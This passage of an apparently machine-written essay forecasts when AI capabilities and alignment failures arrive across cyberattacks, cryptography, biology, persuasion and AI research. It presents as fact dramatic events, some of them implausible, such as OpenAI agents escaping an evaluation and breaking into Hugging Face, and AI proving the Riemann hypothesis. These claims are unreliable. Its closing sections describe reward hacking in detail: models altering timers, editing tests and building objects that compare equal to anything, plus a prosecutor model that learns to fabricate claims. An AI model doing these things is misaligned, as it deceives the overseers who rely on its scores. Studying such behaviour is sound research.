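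AISI puts the doubling time on METR's general software tasks at 4.2 months. Models have therefore improved at attacking software about as fast as at writing it, which suggests that much of the gain in attacking came from general programming skill. Training a model only to write and repair code could also make it better at attacking software.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a long attack from start to finish. It built two simulated networks for this, a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control network that takes 7. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and finds that they got further the more computing power they used, with no sign of levelling off. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one,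 which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were independent and a model had only one try at each, it would have to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time to complete the whole attack 60% of the time.

But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. Real companies have staff and software watching for intruders, so a simulator without them omits a large part of the task. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but one break-in can't show how often such attacks would succeed. There is strong evidence that AI became good at attacking software early, but weaker evidence about how well it does against an alert defender.

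### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, so an AI system that is good at mathematics may become a security problem by finding a way to solve one. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

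The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. US agencies had given a similar warning three days earlier (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

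Outsiders can't tell how crisp the models' task was because the details are secret. Two earlier results are more informative. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

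*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK result is much easier to check than the AES result. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so nobody can confirm it that way. A Lean proof can help, but an expert still has to check that the theorem describes the real cipher. AI helped find both weaknesses, so it can contribute to attacks that are hard to check, at least when experts are working with the model.

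Cryptographic weaknesses also take longer to fix than most software flaws, because a company can often repair a software flaw with an update, but a weak algorithm has to be replaced in every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own in several years, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Someone who judged the danger only by hacking tests could have missed this route, because the relevant skill was mathematics.

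### AI research has easy and hard parts to score

Some AI research is as easy to score as a game. A program can time a piece of code on a chip, check that a faster version gives the same output, and repeat this thousands of times an hour. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important operation in training its Gemini models by 23%, cutting total training time by 1%. This was an early case of AI improving the process that produces AI, in a part of that process where both conditions, clear reward and inexpensive simulation, hold almost perfectly.

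In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks, all with numerical scores. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. One agent wrote faster chip code than any of the experts did. The models' time horizons have since grown from less than an hour to more than METR can reliably measure, so the experts' lead on long tasks may well have disappeared.

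Experiments that involve training a model cost much more. At $2 per chip-hour, an experiment that uses eight chips for an hour costs $16. An RL run with 350,000 such attempts, the number that led to the breakthrough in the Manufactoria puzzles, would cost $5.6 million. An experiment that uses 1,000 chips for a day costs $48,000, and 350,000 of them would cost nearly $17 billion. Developers can therefore train a model by trial and error on small experiments but not on large ones.

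Small experiments are also noisy. If identical training runs differ from one another by about half a percentage point, confirming an improvement of 0.2 points takes around 50 runs of each version. An improvement in a small model may also disappear in a large one. Researchers use small models to simulate large ones, and as with the robot hand, how well the results transfer depends on how accurate the simulation is.

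Choosing what to study has no comparable score. Developers could reward a model for the share of its experiments that succeed, but the model could raise that share by proposing experiments with obvious results. They could instead reward it for ideas that other researchers adopt, but adoption takes years and depends partly on fashion. Even interpreting a result can be hard to score. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra drew the wrong conclusion from accurate numbers because it mistook its own cut-off answers for a finding.

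The thesis is therefore roughly right about which AI research skills improve quickly and which improve slowly, but there is little evidence for the slow ones because hardly anyone measures how well models choose research questions.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Language models often outscore experts on written biology tests, and they also help beginners do better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer, so accuracy itself rose somewhat less than fourfold. The exception was a test with long written answers, where novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

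*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help also works in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that model parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether they completed a core set of three tasks.

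With AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%). Without it, 5 of 76 did (6.6%). The difference is well within chance.

The trial used the leading models of mid-2025: GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini and other members of the GPT-4 family from OpenAI; versions of Gemini 2.5 from Google; and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The versions in the trial had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

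The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These models seem to have given novices a little help, and probably not a great deal.

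Part of the problem was that novices couldn't tell good advice from bad. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the participants didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show physical skills that people rarely write down.

The laboratory tasks were easy to score. Instruments counted living cells and compared genetic sequences with the correct ones, and staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI. But each attempt took so long that eight weeks was barely enough for most people to get through the work once. With so few attempts, participants could learn little from even a clear score, and the same would be true of a model.

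### Would biology give as clear a warning?

SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters, expects dangerous AI capabilities to be harder to recognise in biology than in cybersecurity. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the warning signs in cybersecurity were relatively clear. A model can find a flaw, write an attack and carry it out on a computer, so experts could agree in advance which milestones mattered. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials and do the physical work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to grow gradually as models become more helpful, without a single threshold that everyone recognises.

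Clear warnings weren't enough even in cybersecurity. SecureBio thinks Mythos should not have come as such a shock. Yet the US government, by its own account, improvised its response to Fable, the public model that followed two months later. At one point officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block foreign users.

SecureBio tracks models' biology capabilities with an index that combines several benchmarks. Scores have risen over successive models, although some newer models score lower because they refuse risky questions. A commenter on the post asked how a higher score would prove that a non-expert had become more dangerous in a real laboratory. The question matters because, in the trial of 153 novices, models that had already outscored experts on written tests did not make the novices much more successful at laboratory work.

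Biology experiments are slow for evaluators as well as developers. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then the companies had released newer models. Evaluators could repeat a software test on those models within days, but a new laboratory trial would take months. If biological ability improves through transfer from other skills, it could rise between trials without anyone measuring it. The thesis may be right that this ability arrives late, but evaluators may not detect it until some time after it does.

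Automated laboratories could change the order. Robots can supply some of the manual skill that the novices lacked, and they can run many experiments at once. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI has partnered with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company known for laboratory automation. But robots can't make cells grow faster. Even if each round of experiments took a day, a training run with 450 steps would take about 15 months. Automation should therefore matter most for quick chemical reactions and least for experiments on growing cells or animals.

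Biological design models could change the order differently. They learn from archives of sequences and structures, as AlphaFold did, so they don't need trial and error in a laboratory to learn. NTI adds that AI's ability to write code has made these specialised programs easier to use. But the programs only predict what a design will do, and someone still has to make and test it. Both changes would probably help trained scientists before novices, because scientists can spot a bad suggestion and know what to do with a good one. A trial that tests only novices could therefore miss the benefit to scientists.

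### Persuasion

In a persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI for a few minutes, and rate it again. The change is a number, so it can serve as a reward. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one.

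Using a reward model made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training models to imitate more than 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no clear gain. Both methods used the same kind of data, so this is good evidence that a score can provide information about persuasion that examples alone don't. But on models that companies had already trained heavily, the reward model added only about 0.6 points.

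The gain came with a 2.2-point drop in the open models' share of accurate claims. The reward model selected among replies without changing the model that wrote them, so no RL took place.

RL on real listeners would be slow and noisy. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a model would take about 3,200 conversations with each. At nine minutes per conversation, that is 960 hours of people's time in total. On this evidence, the thesis would imply modest progress in persuasion and no early lead over human experts.

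AI became more persuasive than experts anyway. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and earned more if they did well, but AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The researchers only prompted the models to persuade with facts and did not train them on changes of opinion.

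Much of the lead came from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it matched debaters who had received extra coaching. Imitation of human writing explains this result better than crisp rewards do. Human writing contains an enormous number of arguments, so imitating it could plausibly have brought the AI up to the level of a very good debater, and speed then put it ahead.

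*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI can change people's opinions and actions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

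They found no correlation between the two effects, across 15 combinations of model and prompt in one experiment and eight strategies in the other. Because there were so few comparisons, and the strategies won similar numbers of signatures, they could have missed a modest correlation. Still, a developer who trained a model to change people's opinions would have little reason to expect it to get more of them to act.

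Developers can avoid the cost of human listeners by simulating them. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. A larger model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three messages. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that likelihood. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller prosecutor's average gain rose from 49 points to 86, out of a possible 90, after only 100 training steps.

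The prosecutor also learned to make things up, going from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. False information was among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror. Fabrication may not work as well on people. In the 2025 experiments, a large Llama model told to use fabricated information on human listeners became less accurate but no more persuasive. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a prosecutor trained on an AI juror may be learning that juror's weaknesses.

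Better simulated listeners might help. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) models several reasons people resist persuasion, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being told what to think, and rewards the persuader after every message. Nobody will know whether such practice carries over to real people until researchers test the resulting models on them.

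None of these experiments shows that AI can persuade a whole population. The participants were paid to take part, and most people can ignore a chatbot that wants to discuss politics. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the measured effect remained after a month. An election would be a more relevant test, but it comes once every few years, nobody can rerun it without the AI, and the losing side will dispute what caused the result. Mass persuasion may therefore be the hardest of the four to score, and there is no good evidence yet of how well AI does it.

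### Can four cases confirm the prediction?

The prediction held best for software attacks, which came early, and laboratory biology, which came late. It doesn't fit persuasion. AI was already beating expert debaters in conversation when its help to laboratory novices was still hard to detect, and it did so without being trained on a persuasion score.

Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence. Four capabilities can come in 24 orders, so a random guess has about a 4% chance of being right. But attacking software and automating AI research both depend heavily on programming, so they are hardly independent. Counting them as one leaves six possible orders and a 17% chance. The scores at the start were also chosen after most of the results were known, which makes it easy to favour scores that fit.

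The order also depends on the threshold chosen for each capability, and different choices could produce almost any order. If the threshold in biology is a written test, AI passed it by 2025, before it could complete a simulated attack on a company network. If the threshold is helping a novice succeed in the laboratory, the best trial found no clear effect. Persuasion comes early if the threshold is persuading someone in a paid conversation, but it has no date if the threshold is swaying an election.

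Companies' decisions also matter. They train their models hard on programming because customers want it, and they have good reasons not to train them to help with weapons. Biology would probably lag behind software for this reason alone, whatever its experiments cost.

Comparing tasks within each field is more useful than comparing the order of the four fields, because it holds more of these influences fixed. As the thesis predicts, models did well on written biology before they gave novices much help in a laboratory, and they improved chip code before anyone could show that they chose good research questions. Persuasion also gives the thesis some support, since selecting replies by their predicted effect made models more persuasive and imitating successful conversations didn't. But the gain was small compared with the persuasive ability the models already had from training on human writing.

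## How can a forecaster use the ordering?

Cybersecurity, biology and persuasion each include some tasks that are easy to check and some that are very hard, so one date for a whole field is usually a poor forecast. It works better to divide a harmful outcome into steps:

1. List every step the outcome requires.
2. Score each step on how crisp its reward is, what an attempt costs, and how well AI can already do it.
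3. Estimate a date for each step from evidence about that step.
4. Cross off any step that people or existing tools could supply.
5. Take the latest date that remains.

Suppose the outcome is a ransom attack on a hospital. The dates here are invented.

| Step | Reward | Cost of an attempt | AI's ability now | Date | Who else could do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in the software | Crisp | Very low | High | 2026 | Many experts |
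| Cross a defended network unnoticed | Crisp | High, because practice needs realistic defenders | Moderate | 2028 | A few experts |
| Collect the money without being traced | Clear, but perhaps years late | Very high | Low | 2032 | Existing criminal gangs |

The slowest step sets the date only for attackers who have no other way to do it. An AI system working alone couldn't carry out the whole attack until 2032. A gang that already knows how to collect ransoms needs AI only for the first two steps, so its date is 2028, and a gang with its own expert intruder could benefit now.

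The latest date is also too early if the steps' dates are uncertain. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of being ready by 2028, the chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they always arrive together. Models tend to improve at many things at once, so the real chance is probably somewhere in between. Extra routes to the same harm have the opposite effect. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, there is a 49% chance that at least one works.

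The forecaster must also decide how reliable each step has to be. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) notes that the best models of the time could do hour-long software tasks half the time, but only 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. A rough extrapolation to 99% reliability gives tasks of less than a minute. An employer may need 99%, but an attacker who tries a method that works 10% of the time on ten hospitals has a 65% chance of at least one success. Forecasters who use the usual 50% horizon may therefore predict some harms too late.

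### Is the lagging skill behind, or slower?

If a time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a threshold is

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

Suppose one domain is 50 times behind another and both double every four months. Since log₂ 50 is about 5.6, the weaker domain is 5.6 doublings behind, or about 23 months.

Suppose two domains start at the same level, but one doubles three times a year, the rate for software, and the other doubles 0.6 times a year, the rate for Tesla's self-driving. After two years, the first has grown 64-fold and the second 2.3-fold. The second takes ten years to grow 64-fold.

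| When the leading domain reaches the threshold | Delay if the other is 50 times behind | Delay if the other grows a fifth as fast |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 23 months | 8 years |
| After 4 years | 23 months | 16 years |

If one domain trails another but improves at the same rate, it reaches every threshold after the same delay, but if it improves more slowly, the delay grows as the threshold gets more distant. METR said in 2025 that it didn't know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ in level or in rate of improvement. Its data also included only one domain with very short horizons, so it couldn't show whether such domains usually catch up.

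More data would only slowly improve estimates of how fast a domain is advancing. According to METR, error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows 4-fold. That difference is no larger than the error in a single measurement, so a year of results couldn't reliably separate the two rates, and two years barely could. Yet a threshold 64 times the current horizon would be reached in two years at the faster rate and three at the slower.

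### Mistakes the ordering invites

Forecasters can mistake a delay for safety. On the curve METR uses, a model would succeed about 3% of the time at a task 50 times longer than its 50% time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the success rate rises to 17% after a year and 50% after 23 months. Anyone who tested the first model and saw it fail 97% of the time might reasonably have concluded that the danger was decades away.

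A domain that is hard to check now can also become checkable later. Suppose this happens to the slow domain in the second calculation after two years, because someone trains a good AI judge or builds an accurate simulator, and it then doubles three times a year. It would reach the 64-fold threshold after 3.6 years instead of ten. The forecaster should therefore ask what would make each late step checkable, and whether anyone is working on that.

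Saturated tests cause a different error because they no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the best software time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the 95% range for the March estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, growing from the low end to the high end takes nearly 15 months, so a forecaster starts with more than a year of uncertainty about current capabilities.

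The shape of the curve adds more uncertainty. METR points out that changing one poorly known number, which sets how sharply growth in time horizons will speed up, can move a forecast of automated coding from 2028 to 2050. Extrapolating from the wrong domain is worse. Ho recounts Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that if researchers had measured time horizons with chess, AI in the early 1990s would have seemed able to do work lasting hours or days.

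When no good test exists for a step, the best entry for its date is "unknown" with a wide range, rather than a late date chosen because nobody has seen AI do it. A small trial graded by people can narrow that range, even if it is too expensive to repeat for every model.

### Late arrival and short warning

*Warning time* is the period between the first convincing sign of a capability and the point at which someone could use it to cause harm. Suppose people start to take a capability seriously when a model succeeds 17% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the success rate will reach 50% in just under 11 months. An automated test, run on each new model within days, can give people nearly all of that time. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took about eight months from start to publication, so a similar trial started at the 17% point would leave them less than three months.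 If trials take place only once a year, the first sign could be published after the success rate has reached 50%.

A slow test can still give enough warning if the skill improves slowly. At 0.6 doublings a year, the same rise from 17% to 50% takes more than four years. Warning time is therefore shortest for skills that are slow to test but improve quickly through transfer.

When a capability is hard to check, people can also disagree about whether a warning has already come. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months later. The public gets even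 less warning than evaluators with inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

### How past forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The table gives some of his results.

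| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
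| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where Todd's forecasts were higher than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. The Riemann proof followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because solving hard problems with known answers seemed far from having new ideas.

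Forecasters erred more on checkable tasks than on the other outcomes, but none of those outcomes measures how well AI does hard-to-check work. Revenue and AI's share of work tasks measure adoption, and both are easy to count. A forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will accept by a fixed date, so forecasting contests leave out much the same work as benchmarks do. Forecasters may have misjudged AI's progress at management or policy advice just as badly without anyone scoring the error.

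Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew if the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow a logarithmic curve at first, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny score can need little more progress to become a large one.

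Progress on checkable tasks doesn't always beat expectations, though. Before 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI would improve very quickly at easily verified programming, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by that August. Horizons did grow faster in 2025, doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but the very large jump didn't happen (ryan_greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). The argument that RL favours checkable tasks was sound, but it wasn't enough to predict how much faster AI would improve at them in a particular year.

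*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred, though the gap was smaller than its critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%.

### Will the slowest tasks hold up the rest?

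The AI Futures Project dates coding and research judgment separately, as the procedure recommends. Its *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the group's methods starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates as an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. After including other evidence, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

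In November the group revised its forecast for a harder milestone, placing it before two of those dates. The milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their simplest method extrapolates "research taste", meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Other simple methods give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

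The main reason for the change was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the study that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%.

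The forecast's weak point is its estimate of AI's research taste, which it infers from the overall pace of progress. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, AI's research taste in the typical run equalled a median researcher's by September 2026. METR's tests that November give some reason to doubt this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models, and the companies' unreleased models may have better judgment.

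Critics care about the slowest tasks because those tasks limit how much faster the whole job can go. If judgment takes 20% of researchers' time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, it would go only five times faster. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, warn that gains in some scientific tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still judge which ideas to pursue, and that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments.

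Judgment may become less necessary than the arithmetic assumes. A researcher who can run 300 cheap experiments instead of three doesn't have to choose them as carefully. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This argument is weakest for experiments that need thousands of chips, because faster researchers can't make those much cheaper.

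In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions both the size of the speedup and its implications. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about similar trades, their answers implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli also suspects that growth in computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI assistance does.

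Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli's other objection is that the step from AI research to all those tasks could require data from medicine, business or government that no AI researcher can generate on a computer. METR's study has no evidence about how long that would take. The objection seems right to me as a matter of method, so tasks that depend on such data need a separate forecast date.

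The disagreement is again partly about level and rate. If research judgment is only behind coding, it could follow within a couple of years, but if it improves more slowly, the delay will keep growing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. If METR's staff started to find some of the AI-designed evaluations useful, that would be an early sign of which case holds.

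## Do alignment failures appear first where goals are easy or hard to specify?

An alignment failure occurs when a system competently does something its developers or users don't want. One example is *reward hacking*, also called *specification gaming*, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Another is *sycophancy*, in which a system tells people what they want to hear because training rewarded approval.

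If capabilities arrive early where rewards are crisp, these failures may too. But there is also a good argument that AI goes wrong first on tasks whose goals nobody can write down.

### Arguments for each order

The case for failures coming first on easily scored tasks has four steps:

1. Training is strongest where a program can score attempts and each attempt costs little.
2. Nearly every score has a proxy gap.
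3. The more attempts a system makes, the more likely it is to find a way through the gap, and training then makes that behaviour more common.
4. Failures therefore appear first where a score is easy to write.

The case for failures coming first on hard-to-state goals starts from the score itself:

1. When people can't state a goal, developers reward something they can measure, such as approval.
2. That measure differs from the goal from the first day, so a system doesn't need a long search to find the difference.
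3. The people whose approval sets the score are often the ones who would have to notice that something is wrong.
4. Failures therefore appear first where the goal is hard to state.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives the classic version of this second case. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. The same trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Similarly, machine learning makes it easier to reduce reported crimes, but not necessarily to prevent crime.

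At first, people notice the damage and improve their measures. Christiano expects this to get harder as the systems become too complex for people to follow. Law enforcement might then keep complaints low by suppressing them and hiding its failures. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

Christiano's argument and the argument that failures appear first on easily scored tasks both rely on powerful training against a score that is easy to compute. In Christiano's examples, that score is a proxy for a goal that is hard to state. The disagreement is therefore about whether strong training or a wide gap between the score and the goal does more to make failures appear early.

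Failures can appear first where goals are easy to specify or where they are hard, depending on how common the bad behaviour is at the start and how quickly each model is trained. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of a rewarded behaviour by 1.1. If a coding model initially fakes a test result once in 10,000 attempts, faking takes about 97 steps to reach half of all attempts. If a chatbot already flatters people in a third of its answers, flattery takes about seven steps to reach half. The chatbot therefore reaches half first unless the coding model gets more than about 13 times as many steps in the same period.

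Critics of Christiano's argument can point out that companies and governments have long pursued bad measures without catastrophe. According to a reply quoted in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, the argument requires only that measurable goals become easier to pursue than other goals, not that competition become fiercer than before. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse problems like Facebook's manipulative pursuit of clicks. If so, the damage might not last, but this kind of failure could still come first.

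### Cheating on scored tasks

The oldest cases come from simulators and games. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm learned to land a simulated aircraft by creating a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The boat circled, hitting the same few targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

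These cases fit the argument about easy scores, but they are weak evidence about the order in which failures appear. Almost all RL at the time took place in games and simulators, so failures could hardly have appeared first anywhere else.

In June 2025 METR reported that recent language models had cheated on scored research-engineering tasks. OpenAI's o3, for example, altered the clock that the scoring program used to time the model's work. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a repeat of one task, in which an AI judge found that o3 cheated in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but adding one more specific to the situation reduced the cheating to 3 runs in 10. Ten runs give only a rough rate, though chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

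Cheating is much rarer on a broader set of tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR found GPT-5 cheating in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%), and that the rate on *EvilGenie*'s own unambiguous problems was 0.7%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that such rates depend on the task and on the software around the model, so it does not conclude from them that larger models cheat more.

Zhong and colleagues took programming problems and changed a test so that it contradicted the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions imply 2. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any solution that passed had to break the rules, which made cheating easy to count.

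GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench problems. When the researchers instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54%. On self-contained programming puzzles with a single altered test, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite a ban on doing so. Others used subtler methods, such as creating an object that evaluates as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks both succeed.

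These rates describe how models behave when they can't get the score honestly, so they don't conflict with the 2.3% METR found on ordinary tasks. They are strong evidence that a crisp score can lead a model to cheat, but we can infer little from them about how often people will encounter cheating in everyday programming.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated and broke into an outside company, Hugging Face. This was much more serious than a faked test. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers. The break-in is a very direct case of pursuing the score, and it also shows that a failure that begins with a scored task can cause harm that the score doesn't measure.

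### When cheating on code leads to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. They did not train or instruct it to deceive anyone.

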